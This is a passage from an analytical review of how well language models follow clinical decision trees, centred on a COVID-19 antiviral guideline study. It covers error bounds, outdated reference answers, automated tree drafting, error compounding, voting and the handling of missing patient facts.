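All four models in the 2024 study are obsolete. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled several versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5 Turbo to stop working for outside programmers on 23 October 2026. Oniani and colleagues do not name the exact versions they used, so an exact repeat is probably no longer possible.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 39 patients on current models. Lu and colleagues used three much larger test sets for their October 2026 comparison, and Shen and colleagues chose Deng and colleagues' tree method, not BDT, as the method to outperform. The study is still cited, sometimes inaccurately. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* describes its method as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first searches a collection for relevant text, but none of the three Pittsburgh methods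 searches for anything.

We would learn little about the best models from a rerun, because GPT-4 already reached the top of the scale and a stronger model could only match it. The set might still help show whether the graph prompt now works with small models, or why the physicians disliked GPT-4's responses.

*Procedural Guideline Execution Training Improves LLM Performance in Rule-Based Clinical Tasks* (Boonmee, 2025) is a preprint that looks like a follow-up. It proposes training a model to write out each guideline rule it applies, whether the patient meets the condition, and which rule comes next. It lists the same four model families, also uses invented COVID-19 patients, and reports that the trained models did better than BDT.

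These results can't count as evidence, because nobody can verify them from the text. Boonmee gives the number of patients only as "substantial", does not state how many clinicians rated the responses, and provides no data or code. Boonmee also describes adjusting the internal parameters of all four models, but OpenAI has never released GPT-4's parameters, and the preprint doesn't explain how they were adjusted without access to them. The idea is reasonable, and Shen and colleagues tested a related one with a method they describe in far more detail.

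### The error rate behind a perfect score

Suppose that GPT-4 with BDT really did get all 39 patients right. This doesn't mean that its error rate is zero. If a system gets a proportion $p$ of patients wrong, the chance that it gets $n$ independent patients all right is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect score would still turn up one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^{39} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/39} \approx 0.074.$$

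A perfect score on 39 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 7.4%, or one patient in 14. A system would need to handle 299 patients without an error to bring this upper bound below 1%. Each of the physicians' perfect ratings is based on seven responses, which gives an upper bound of 35%.

The four runs don't improve on this bound, because they repeat the same 39 patients. Counting the 156 answers as 156 patients would wrongly give a bound of 1.9%. If GPT-4 reads "her liver thanks her for that" correctly once, it will probably do so again. The repeated runs therefore show that GPT-4 is consistent on these descriptions, but not whether it would read a new phrase correctly.

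Even the 7.4% bound on the error rate is optimistic, because the 39 patients are not independent. The patient born in 1989 and the other two who should get the reduced dose of Paxlovid have the same weight, blood disorder, filtration rate and access to remdesivir, and none takes other medicines, so they are nearly the same patient described in different words. If the model always got the three versions of a path all right or all wrong, the test would contain only 13 independent cases, and the bound would rise to 21%. The right bound is presumably between 7.4% and 21%. For any single path, three correct answers leave a bound of 63%.

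The bound also applies only to patients like those in the test. No test patient who should get Paxlovid has a filtration rate between 32 and 61, so a model that switched to the full dose at 45 instead of 60 would still score perfectly, but it would give too much nirmatrelvir to a real patient with a rate of 50. Three patients per path are enough to cover every branch, but too few to show which cutoffs a model uses.

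### One tree behind the patients, the answers and the prompts

The thirteen paths for which the group wrote patients, the reference answers, and the guideline content of the prompts all came from the same tree. The scores would therefore not reveal an error in the tree. For example, if the tree had mistakenly listed 20 instead of 30 as the minimum kidney filtration rate for Paxlovid, GPT-4 could have recommended Paxlovid to a patient with a rate of 29 and still scored a point.

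The physicians' ratings provide only a weak outside check. The raters could object to a recommendation on medical grounds, but physicians on the team had advised on the changes to the guideline, and people who helped shape a decision tree are less likely than others to notice its flaws.

Oniani and colleagues chose this design so that their patients would cover every path. A random sample from a clinic might not include a 17-year-old with failing kidneys and no access to remdesivir, and a mistake on her path would then go unnoticed. Programmers test software similarly, with at least one input for each branch. The design also makes errors easier to trace. The reference answer matches the tree by construction, so a wrong recommendation must come from how the model read the patient or chose a branch, or from the scoring.

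*CancerGUIDE* (2025), a study of cancer guidelines, warns that invented cases often fail to capture clinical complexity. But it also argues against using the treatments that real patients received as reference answers, because doctors consider preferences, drug supplies and local rules that the guideline leaves out. *MedGUIDE* later applied the path-by-path design to many more trees. A model listed every path, people checked the list, and other models wrote patient cases to match.

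This kind of test can miss a model's failure to mention a possible serious problem. One of the medium patients is an 11-year-old girl who weighs 32 kg, has a chronic lung disease and cannot get remdesivir. Her description also gives a filtration rate of 4, which may be a typing error but would mean that her kidneys have almost stopped working. In the reconstructed tree, a child of her age and weight never reaches the kidney question, so the reference answer is monitoring and supportive care. A model that recommends this without mentioning her kidneys gets full marks in the automatic scoring.

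## Comparing encoded trees with the guidelines they come from

The 39 reference answers came from the COVID-19 tree, so checking whether the tree states the guidance correctly requires comparing it with the guidance itself. Oniani and colleagues mention giving body weight a larger role but do not list their other changes to the IDSA roadmap, so a reader cannot tell which branches come from the IDSA and which from the physicians in Pittsburgh. However, US guidance from the same period shows what doctors had to determine before choosing a drug, and the tree seems to omit some of it.

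### Questions missing from the tree

The most important gap is how long the patient has been ill. NIH (2021) advised doctors to start molnupiravir within five days of the first symptoms, and NIH (2022) allowed seven days for remdesivir. Paxlovid also has a five-day limit. Sutter County's *Therapeutic Algorithm for Covid-19 Patient with Mild-Moderate Symptoms* (2023), a Californian flowchart updated three weeks before the roadmap, includes a branch based on these limits, in which patients past day five but within day seven get remdesivir.

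None of the 39 descriptions gives the day symptoms began. If the patient born in 1989 had fallen ill six days ago, the reconstructed tree would still lead to the reduced dose of Paxlovid, while the county's flowchart would lead to remdesivir. On day nine, it would be too late for any of the three drugs.

Oniani and colleagues do mention the duration of symptoms, but as a factor in sorting patients into high and low risk. This is odd, because starting treatment too late rules out a drug without lowering the patient's risk. If the original tree contains a question about duration, the model had to answer it from descriptions that don't include that information.

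The tree's question about liver disease may also be too coarse. The county's flowchart rules out Paxlovid only for patients in class C of the Child-Pugh scale, which grades liver disease from A (mild) to C (severe). The test descriptions mention "hepatic impairment" without a grade. If the tree also omits the grade, it rules out Paxlovid for people with mild liver disease who could safely take it. This doesn't affect any reference answer, because the patients with liver trouble either have another reason to avoid Paxlovid or have liver failure.

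A subtler problem is that the group lost a qualification that decides the treatment when it reworded one of the easy descriptions. In the easy description, the patient's medicines "cannot be held, dose adjusted or substituted while Paxlovid is given". In the medium description for the same path, the medicines only have to conflict with Paxlovid. A patient whose one conflicting medicine is a statin (a cholesterol drug) can usually stop it for five days and take Paxlovid, so she could have it under the first wording but not the second.

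The order of preference among the drugs, however, looks right. In 2021 the NIH reserved molnupiravir for patients who could not receive any of the alternatives, and the county put remdesivir ahead of molnupiravir. The current IDSA guideline (2026) keeps the same order, with Paxlovid first.

### The rules in December 2026

Some of the rules have changed since the roadmap was last updated on 2 February 2023. Pfizer's *PAXLOVID (nirmatrelvir tablets; ritonavir tablets) Prescribing Information*, revised in February 2026, gives the current Paxlovid rules. The US Food and Drug Administration's web page *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* gives the legal status of COVID-19 drugs. Dzintars's *Molnupiravir*, in a Johns Hopkins drug guide, sets out the limits on that drug, and the City of Chicago's *COVID-19 Treatment* lists the age and weight limits for remdesivir. ContagionLive's *FDA No Longer Requires Positive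 COVID-19 Test to Use 2 Antivirals* covers the end of the testing requirement.

| Rule | COVID-19 tree | Current US rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | First question | Paxlovid and molnupiravir no longer require one | February 2023 |
| Paxlovid, time limit | No test patient has an onset date | Within 5 days of first symptoms | On the February 2026 label |
| Paxlovid, age and weight | 12 or over, at least 40 kg | Full approval for adults; emergency authorisation for ages 12 to 17 at 40 kg or more | Approval 2023; authorisation ends 29 June 2027 |
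| Paxlovid, eGFR 30 to 59 | Reduced dose | Same | On the February 2026 label |
| Paxlovid, eGFR below 30 | No Paxlovid | A lower dose, once a day | January 2025 |
| Paxlovid, liver | No Paxlovid with impairment (no grade given) | Not recommended in severe impairment | On the February 2026 label |
| Remdesivir, time limit | No test patient has an onset date | Within 7 days of first symptoms | NIH advice, January 2022 |
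| Remdesivir, children | Dose by weight if under 12 or under 40 kg | From 28 days old and 3 kg | Undated city guidance |
| Molnupiravir | Adults with no other option | Same, within 5 days of first symptoms | NIH advice, December 2021; authorisation ends 29 June 2027 |

The tree's opening question became outdated almost immediately, because the FDA dropped the testing requirement in the month of the roadmap's last update. A doctor who is confident of the diagnosis can prescribe Paxlovid despite a negative test, but the tree sends every patient with a negative test to vaccination.

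The end of the emergency authorisations will matter more. On 29 June 2026 the US health secretary decided that the emergency justifying them would end on 29 June 2027. The FDA based its authorisation of molnupiravir on a declaration of 27 March 2020, which Rural Health Information Hub's *HHS* (2026) identifies as the one that is ending. Unless the FDA approves molnupiravir first, two of the tree's thirteen endpoints will then recommend a drug without legal authorisation. Paxlovid for 12- to 17-year-olds also depends on an emergency authorisation. The IDSA revised its advice on treating children and adolescents on 23 September 2026.

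Other changes don't show up in a tree because they affect lists that the tree only refers to. For example, the answer to "Takes drugs that conflict with Paxlovid?" depends on which drugs conflict. Pfizer's February 2026 patient leaflet includes suzetrigine, a painkiller, among the medicines that rule out Paxlovid. The list in the February 2025 label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, did not include it. For a patient taking suzetrigine, "no" could therefore be correct in 2025 and wrong in 2026, even though the node's wording is the same.

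The right answer also depends on the country. Pfizer wrote to doctors in New Zealand on 13 October 2025 about revised advice for people with severe kidney impairment (*PAXLOVID (nirmatrelvir/ritonavir) treatment in patients with severe renal impairment*), nine months after the US label changed.

### A patient whose correct answer has changed

Three of the 39 descriptions concern a 19-year-old woman who weighs 42 kg, has an eGFR of 29 and cannot get remdesivir. In the medium and hard versions she has had a bone marrow transplant, and in the easy version a recent operation puts her at high risk. The reference answer is molnupiravir, because her kidney function is too low for Paxlovid.

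That was correct when the study appeared in January 2024. According to a later FDA staff memo, doctors could previously give Paxlovid only to patients with an eGFR above 30. Since January 2025 the US label has listed a dose for patients below 30, including those on dialysis. They take 300 mg of nirmatrelvir with 100 mg of ritonavir once on the first day, then 150 mg with 100 mg once a day for four days. The label changed after EPIC-SRI, a trial without a comparison group that measured the drug's safety and its level in the body in people with severe kidney impairment.

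So the woman should now get Paxlovid. The IDSA advises doctors to consider it first, and to check whether Paxlovid or remdesivir is possible before using molnupiravir. To get Paxlovid, she must be within five days of her first symptoms and not be taking a medicine that conflicts with it. Her descriptions list no medicines, but a transplant patient may well be on drugs that suppress the immune system, and some of those interact dangerously with Paxlovid.

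Two more answers are doubtful. Both are for 17-year-old girls who weigh 40 kg, have severely impaired kidneys and cannot get remdesivir. The tree gives supportive care because molnupiravir is only for adults. But FDA rules let doctors prescribe Paxlovid from the age of 12 at this weight, and the FDA instructions for the emergency authorisation include the pack for severe kidney impairment. Both girls could therefore have an antiviral until June 2027.

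A model that applied the current US rules could therefore lose five points for good answers and score 34 out of 39 (87%), while one that followed the tree would score 100%. Unless the expected answers are corrected first, rerunning the test on a recent model will penalise up-to-date knowledge. The share of real patients affected is probably much smaller than five in 39, because the group wrote three patients for every path, however rare.

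Some answers are still correct because a second reason supports them. The 17-year-old with an eGFR of 29 who can get remdesivir also takes medicines that conflict with Paxlovid, so remdesivir remains the right choice even though her kidney function is no longer a reason for it. Rerunning her case and checking only the final recommendation would miss the outdated kidney rule.

### How models draft trees

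People encoded the COVID-19 roadmap by hand, which is feasible for one page of guidance. But there are thousands of guidelines, and several teams now have a language model write the first draft of the encoding.

Deng and colleagues used a language model to convert three guidelines into decision trees. For headache and prostate cancer, they first picked out the relevant passages themselves, so the model did not have to find them. A program then split long text into segments, the model turned each segment into a small tree, and the program merged these into one. For back pain, they gave the model an image of the official flowchart. The prompt set a fixed format with a name, criteria and an action for each node.

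The format has two kinds of node. A simple node covers one feature, such as a thunderclap headache (one that peaks within seconds), and a "yes" triggers a referral. A multi-criteria node contains a list and a threshold, for example at least two of three features for migraine. The model sometimes got this threshold wrong. Three yes/no features give eight possible combinations of answers, four of which include at least two features. Only one combination qualifies if the draft requires all three features, and seven qualify if it requires just one, so either error changes the result for three of the eight.

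The model also had trouble with time limits. It did not always treat "symptoms lasting more than six weeks" as a condition in the same way as a symptom, and it extracted the order of events less precisely than other criteria. Back pain guidance depends heavily on time limits because the right action changes as the weeks pass. The model also grouped loosely related assessments in one node and got some feature names slightly wrong.

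Splitting a guideline into segments probably adds the risk of losing restrictions stated elsewhere in the text. If the opening paragraph restricts everything that follows to adults, a model given only a later segment does not receive that restriction. Whoever merges the small trees has to add it back.

Deng and colleagues compared every CPGPrompt tree with its guideline by hand, then either changed the prompt and generated the tree again or edited the tree directly. They note that two earlier systems also needed intensive manual checking: MedDM, which Li and colleagues built from flowcharts, and Text2MDT, which extracts trees from medical prose. Deng and colleagues' account suggests that CPGPrompt still needs a good deal of manual checking.

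Chen and colleagues worked with too many guidelines to take this kind of care. They collected 2,274 guidelines in English and Chinese, published between 2020 and 2025, and left out those that consist mainly of flowcharts. One program converted the PDF files into text, another restored the layout, and GPT-5.2 extracted a tree from each guideline. Listing every route from the top of each tree to a leaf produced 42,353 paths, about 19 per guideline.

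### Why a low error rate can mislead

Chen and colleagues sampled 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths and fewer than 1% of the patient cases. Deng and colleagues describe mistakes in trees for just three guidelines. The two teams checked different things, so the low rates in the first study don't show that GPT-5.2 drafts trees almost flawlessly, although it is a newer model and may well be better.

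Deng and colleagues compared each tree with the guideline. Chen and colleagues, using a model and human reviewers, mainly checked whether the tree, the path and the patient case agreed with one another. The path is copied from the tree, so those two will nearly always agree. If the tree misstates a threshold, the path repeats the mistake and the model writes a patient to match, so all three agree despite the error. The reviewers excluded "unsupported decision logic", which may have caught some such errors, but Chen and colleagues do not describe a systematic comparison with the source text.

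Checking a sample of paths also cannot reveal a missing one. If the model overlooks a recommendation for pregnant women, the tree has no path for them, so the sample can't include one. The check therefore estimates precision but not recall. Similarly, all thirteen paths in the COVID-19 tree look sensible, and a reader would notice the missing time limit only by comparing the tree with a guideline that has one.

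Even taken at face value, 0.5% of paths is more than it sounds. If the errors were spread evenly and independently, the share of guidelines with at least one faulty path would be

$$1 - 0.995^{18.6} \approx 0.09,$$

or about one in eleven. In practice errors would cluster, because a wrong threshold near the top of a tree damages every path below it. That would mean fewer faulty trees, but each would be faulty for many more patients.

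A stricter test would treat the encoding as one function $\hat{f}$ and the guideline as another, $f$, and estimate how often they agree:

$$\text{encoding faithfulness} = P\big(\hat{f}(X) = f(X)\big).$$

To check an encoded tree against its guideline, a second team would encode the guideline without seeing the first tree. A program would then run both trees on thousands of patients, including some with values exactly at each cutoff, and count the disagreements. Each disagreement would point to an error in one of the trees or an ambiguity in the guideline. For example, the FDA's memo describes the old rule as "greater than 30", while the label puts a patient with an eGFR of exactly 30 in the group that gets the reduced dose. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues describe a test like this, so the faithfulness of automatically drafted trees remains largely unmeasured.

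### What yes/no questions leave out

A tree can match every precise rule in a guideline and still lose part of its meaning, because some of the guidance is deliberately imprecise. The COVID-19 tree allows two answers to "Risk factor for severe COVID-19?", but the IDSA now describes risk as a continuum. Its guideline has one list of conditions that put a patient at high risk and another of conditions that raise the risk less. A patient counts as high-risk with one condition from the first list or "several" from the second, and the IDSA calls both lists illustrative.

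To encode this, a programmer has to decide whether "several" means two or three and what to do about conditions on neither list. These decisions may be reasonable, but the IDSA didn't make them. The resulting tree looks more exact than the guideline, and its users will not know why unless the programmer left a note.

The reference answers also leave out the strength of the evidence. The NIH rated its 2022 recommendation of remdesivir BIIa, a code for the strength of the recommendation and the kind of evidence behind it. The IDSA writes that molnupiravir "may be considered", and it wants doctors to explain the drug's uncertain benefits, its possible effects on fertility and the concern that it might cause mutations. The reference answer for molnupiravir is "800 mg (four 200 mg capsules) orally twice daily for 5 days", stated as firmly as the answer for Paxlovid. A tree could include the caveat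 as a note at the leaf, but the Pittsburgh tree's recommendations have no such note, and a test that compares only recommendations doesn't require one.

Patient preference is harder to encode. The IDSA lists patients' values among the factors that determine the choice of drug. In the COVID-19 test, preference enters only through the question about access to remdesivir, which some patients cannot get because they have no infusion centre nearby and do not want to be admitted to hospital. There is no branch for a patient who would rather have three infusions than give up her regular medicines for five days. Someone could add one, but to cover all preferences they would have to foresee every one that might matter, and patients often form a preference only after a doctor has explained the options.

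Judgement matters most where medicines interact. The IDSA's examples show how much the one question about conflicting drugs has to cover:

| Patient's other medicine | IDSA's advice |
|---|---|
| A statin | Pause it and give Paxlovid |
| Clopidogrel, which prevents clots after a recent heart procedure | Do not combine it with Paxlovid |
| Tacrolimus or cyclosporine, after a transplant | A transplant centre may be able to adjust the dose; many outpatient clinics cannot |

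For tacrolimus, the right answer depends on who is treating the patient, which even a complete description of the patient doesn't include. A mistake with this interaction is also the most likely to cause harm, since the FDA's 2025 label says that reported serious reactions most often involved the drug class that includes tacrolimus and cyclosporine.

The clopidogrel case is also a conflict between two guidelines. The patient's heart treatment calls for clopidogrel, and the COVID-19 guidance recommends Paxlovid first. A program that ran a separate tree for each disease would recommend both drugs unless one tree included a check for the drug recommended by the other. The COVID-19 tree includes a general version of this check and would send this patient to remdesivir. But if remdesivir is unavailable, the doctor has to weigh molnupiravir's uncertain benefit against changing the heart treatment,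 an option the COVID-19 tree doesn't include.

Checking for such conflicts in advance soon becomes a large job. Ten guidelines form 45 pairs. With eight recommendations in each, that makes

$$45 \times 8 \times 8 = 2{,}880$$

pairs of recommendations to examine, before anyone considers three diseases at once. Most pairs will be harmless, but somebody has to establish that, and repeat the work when a guideline changes.

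### The case for explicit encodings

Defenders of explicit trees can fairly reply that every fault described here came to light because there was something to inspect. The outdated kidney rule is visible in the test answers. A model that learned the old limit during training has no line that a pharmacist can read and correct. And the correction is short:

```
Severe liver impairment?      [until 2025: eGFR below 30, or liver impairment]
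|-- yes: remdesivir questions, as before
|-- no:  Takes drugs that conflict with Paxlovid?
         |-- yes: remdesivir questions, as before
         |-- no:  eGFR 60 or above?
                  |-- yes: Paxlovid, full dose
                  |-- no:  eGFR 30 or above?      [new: US label, January 2025]
                           |-- yes: Paxlovid, reduced dose twice a day
                           |-- no:  Paxlovid, once-daily dose
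```

The tree now has fourteen paths and nine recommendations. Each changed node has a date and a source beside it so that readers can check the change. A stored copy of the old version shows which rule applied to a patient treated in 2024.

The edit could also introduce a new error. If someone removed the old kidney limit but forgot to add the new question, the tree would assign the 19-year-old the reduced dose twice a day. Over five days she would take 1,500 mg of nirmatrelvir instead of the 900 mg the label prescribes. To catch this kind of error, the team needs test patients on both sides of every changed limit.

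The Pittsburgh study had several copies of the guideline: the tree, the if-else prompt, the Python graph, the worked examples and the 39 reference answers. All of them would need the same change. An old worked example that rejects Paxlovid at an eGFR of 29 would contradict the new rule in the same prompt, and it is hard to predict which one a model would follow. Keeping one dated master version and generating the other copies from it would be safer.

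Inspection helps only if someone is responsible for it. Hospitals can plan a year ahead for changes with a known date, such as the end of the emergency authorisations on 29 June 2027. But the new kidney dose came from a trial, and a hospital using the tree would have learned of it only by checking the drug's label for changes.

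## What arithmetic predicts about errors along a path

Even if the guideline is encoded without errors, the model has to answer every question on a patient's path. The longest paths in the reconstructed COVID-19 tree have eight questions, and one wrong answer usually leads to the wrong treatment. A model can therefore answer nearly every question correctly and still choose the wrong treatment for a sizable share of patients.

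### From one question to a whole path

Suppose the model answers each question correctly with probability $p$, and that a mistake on one question makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of two right answers is $p \times p$, and for a path of $d$ questions

$$P(\text{whole path correct}) = p^d.$$

| Accuracy per question | 3 questions | 8 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
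| 99% | 97% | 92% | 82% |
| 98% | 94% | 85% | 67% |
| 95% | 86% | 66% | 36% |

To get 99% of eight-question paths right, the model would need $p = 0.99^{1/8} \approx 0.9987$, or about one mistake in 800 questions. BDT makes two calls per node, so $p$ is the chance that both are correct. If each call is correct 99% of the time, $p$ is about 98%.

Errors are less likely on short paths, such as the one for a patient with a negative COVID-19 test, which has only one question. At 98% accuracy per question, the chance of getting a whole path right averages 89% across the tree's thirteen paths, but a clinic's own average would depend on how many of its patients take the long paths.

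### Where the formula misleads

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this formula only a baseline, because a system can recover from an error and errors can depend on one another. Both reasons apply to clinical decision trees.

A model can recover from a wrong answer when different branches lead to the same recommendation. For the 17-year-old with an eGFR of 29, for example, a wrong answer about her kidneys can still lead to standard-dose remdesivir. Her correct path has six questions, so a model that answers each one correctly with probability $p = 0.95$ follows the whole path with probability $0.95^6$, or 73.5%. The probability that it gets only the kidney question wrong and then answers the next two correctly is $p^4(1-p)p^2$, about 3.7%, which raises the chance of the right recommendation to 77.2%.

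Mistakes also cluster in patients whose notes are hard to read. Suppose the model never errs on 90% of patients but gets only 80% of questions right for the other 10%. Its average is 98%, for which the formula predicts 85% of eight-question paths correct. The true share is higher:

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8^8 \approx 0.917.$$

The formula is too pessimistic about the group as a whole, but only 17% of the hard patients get a correct path.

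Differences in difficulty between questions have the opposite effect and make the formula's estimate too high. If the model always gets seven questions on a path right and the eighth only 60% of the time, its average accuracy per question is 95%. The formula then predicts 66% of paths correct, but the true figure is 60%.

In single-prompt execution, an early mistake stays in the text the model reads during later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls the resulting run of errors self-conditioning, and estimates that something similar lay behind 20% to 48% of failures on three benchmarks of multi-step tasks. Self-conditioning doesn't change the share of perfect paths, since it starts only after a first mistake, but it makes recovery less likely. BDT avoids the problem by leaving earlier replies out of later prompts.

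A wrong answer near the top can also prevent the program from asking the remaining questions. This matters when someone estimates $p$ from test results. Suppose the true accuracy is 95%, every mistake leads off an eight-question path, and the scorer marks each unasked question as wrong. The measured accuracy is then

$$\frac{p + p^2 + \dots + p^8}{8} \approx 0.80.$$

Raising 0.80 to the eighth power gives a prediction of 17% of paths correct instead of 66%, because the scorer counted each mistake several times. The estimate of $p$ should include only questions that the program asked.

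### Nodes that count criteria

Some nodes combine several answers, like Deng and colleagues' migraine node, which requires two of three features. If each answer is right 95% of the time, the accuracy of the node depends on the patient:

| Features the patient really has | Chance that the node comes out right |
|---|---|
| None | 99.3% |
| One | 90.7% |
| Two | 90.7% |
| Three | 99.3% |

For a patient with exactly two features, the model gets the node right if it finds both, which has probability $p^2 = 0.9025$, or if it misses one and wrongly reports the absent third feature, which adds $2p(1-p)^2 \approx 0.005$. For a patient with all three, the model can miss one and still get the node right. A test made up of clear-cut patients would therefore overstate the model's accuracy on patients near the node's threshold.

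### Asking three times and taking a vote

The program could also ask the same question three times and take the majority answer. If errors are independent, the vote is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.993 \quad \text{at } p = 0.95.$$

If errors are independent, taking the majority answer from three calls per question instead of one raises the share of correct eight-question paths from 66% to 94%. If the model repeats the same misreading every time, accuracy stays at 95% per question and the extra calls don't help. In an intermediate case, three of the five percentage points of error might come from passages the model always misreads and the rest from random slips. Voting then gives 96.9% accuracy per question and about 78% per path.

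The strongest evidence for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). It tested GPT-4.1 mini on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, the solution took over a million moves. For each move, the system collected answers until one led by three votes, and it finished without an error. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times, so the errors were close to independent. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting.

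But every prompt in that experiment contained the strategy and the exact position of the discs. The clinical equivalent is choosing a branch when the patient facts are already clearly stated. Reading a note is different, because the model reads the same awkward phrase on every attempt and may misread it the same way each time.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for what such votes are worth. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of any two answers, $N$ answers count as

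$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, three answers are worth 1.9 and eight are worth 2.6.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help the vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off across five benchmarks. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to agree. A yes/no node has only one possible wrong answer, so this measure doesn't carry over directly. The relevant measure there is how often a model that gets a patient wrong once gets the same patient wrong again, which a team can find by rerunning its own cases.

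Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, the models a hospital would be most likely to combine.

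### When the note doesn't say

No amount of voting can recover a fact that is missing from the note. A yes/no node has no place for "not stated", so the model has to turn silence into a no or a guess. The designer can choose among three policies, which have quite different effects when a COVID-19 note omits kidney function:

| Policy | Result in the COVID-19 tree | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as no | Reduced dose of Paxlovid, if nothing else rules it out | A wrong dose that looks like an ordinary recommendation |
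| Ask | A doctor finds the result or orders a test, and the program continues | Delay, and some questions that nobody can answer |
| Stop | No recommendation | More work for the doctor, including on cases the model would have got right |

In the first result, the program treats the missing value as not below 30 and then as not 60 or above, so it classifies the patient as having moderately impaired kidneys without any evidence. If someone reworded the last question as "eGFR below 60?", the same note would lead to the full dose. Similarly, an adult with no recorded weight gets a no at "Aged 12 or over, and at least 40 kg?" and, if remdesivir is available, a weight-based dose that nobody can calculate.

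Stopping when a fact is missing is safer for the individual patient but soon becomes impractical as paths get longer. If a path requires eight facts and each is independently missing from 5% of notes, a program that stops at every gap will stop for $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%, of patients on that path.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) measured some of these drawbacks on 50 synthetic diagnostic cases, each at four levels of completeness. In one version, the model could only diagnose or abstain. In the other, it could diagnose, ask for one more fact, or hand the case to a doctor. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the second version removed 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but also lost 43 of 105 correct ones. It turned 15 of 63 abstentions into correct diagnoses. The model also asked for more information in half of the cases that were already complete.

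A better node would allow a third answer, "unknown". HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification*, a standard for writing clinical rules, uses true, false and null. A missing fact then matters only when the result depends on it. If a node asks "eGFR below 30, or liver impairment?" and the kidney result is missing, the answer is still yes for a patient with liver impairment, but unknown for a patient without it. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives a model similar options for checking patients against trial criteria (met, not met, insufficient) and tells it to keep any default stated in the question. Such defaults make sense for clinical trees too. If an outpatient note doesn't mention oxygen, the answer to a question about it is probably no, but a note that doesn't mention kidney function is little evidence either way.

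The model also has to use the third answer, and many models avoid it. In *CLEAR* (2026), models that could choose between one wrong answer and a request for help asked for help only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), GPT-4.1 never chose to abstain when it had the option.

Newer models do better when the task is to apply written rules. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if hospital incidents fell under Minnesota's reporting rules, and withheld a decisive fact in 1,362 of the 5,074 cases. The models could ask questions before they answered. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F-score of 0.88 for recognising that something was missing and GPT-5.5 had 0.82, while the much smaller Mistral-Small-3.2 had 0.28. The two leading models scored about 0.77 for asking about the right fact.

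### A test on Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, has a tool called RoB 2 for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial may have distorted its result. According to *ROBoto2* (2025), it covers five domains, such as randomisation and missing data, with three to seven questions each. Flowcharts turn the answers into a rating for each domain (low risk, some concerns or high risk) and then for the whole trial.

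Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, built a benchmark on this tool from 626 expert assessments of 201 trials, with 22 questions each. It tests the appraisal of published trials and not patient care, but the procedure branches in the same way as a guideline tree. The benchmark checks three things:

- Ten of the questions apply only after certain earlier answers. The branch score is the share of these that the model handles properly, by answering when the question applies and writing "not applicable" when it doesn't. It does not check whether the answer is true.
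- The domain score is the share of domain ratings that match what the flowchart gives for the model's own answers.
- The overall rating must match the worst domain rating.

The Complete Consistency Rate is the share of assessments with no deviations, either at one level or at all three. If branch errors are independent, the rate for branches should be close to the branch score raised to the tenth power. Huang and colleagues calculated this for three models, and the same method works for the other seven. Multiplying a model's five domain scores gives a similar prediction for domains. All figures are percentages.

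| Model | Branch score | Ten branches, predicted | Ten branches, observed | Five domains, predicted | Five domains, observed | All levels, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 36.4 | 38.9 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 75.3 | 77.4 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 23.8 |
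| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0 | 43.5 | 41.7 | 31.9 | 37.1 | 18.9 |
| Baichuan M3 | 94.0 | 54.0 | 46.8 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Baichuan M2 | 85.9 | 21.8 | 23.7 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

The simple formula's branch prediction is within about two points of the observed rate for the first five models. The largest gap is seven points, for Baichuan M3.

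Compounding of small errors explains only part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from 98.88% to 45.13%, although Huang and colleagues present it as the cause. At 98.88% per step, it would take about 70 steps to fall that far, and the branch score covers only ten. Most of the fall comes from the domain ratings, especially the one on departures from the planned treatment, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 58%. It scores at least 88% in each of the other four domains. Raising the weak domain to 88% would increase the predicted rate from 47% to 71%, while perfect scores in the other four would increase it only to 58%.

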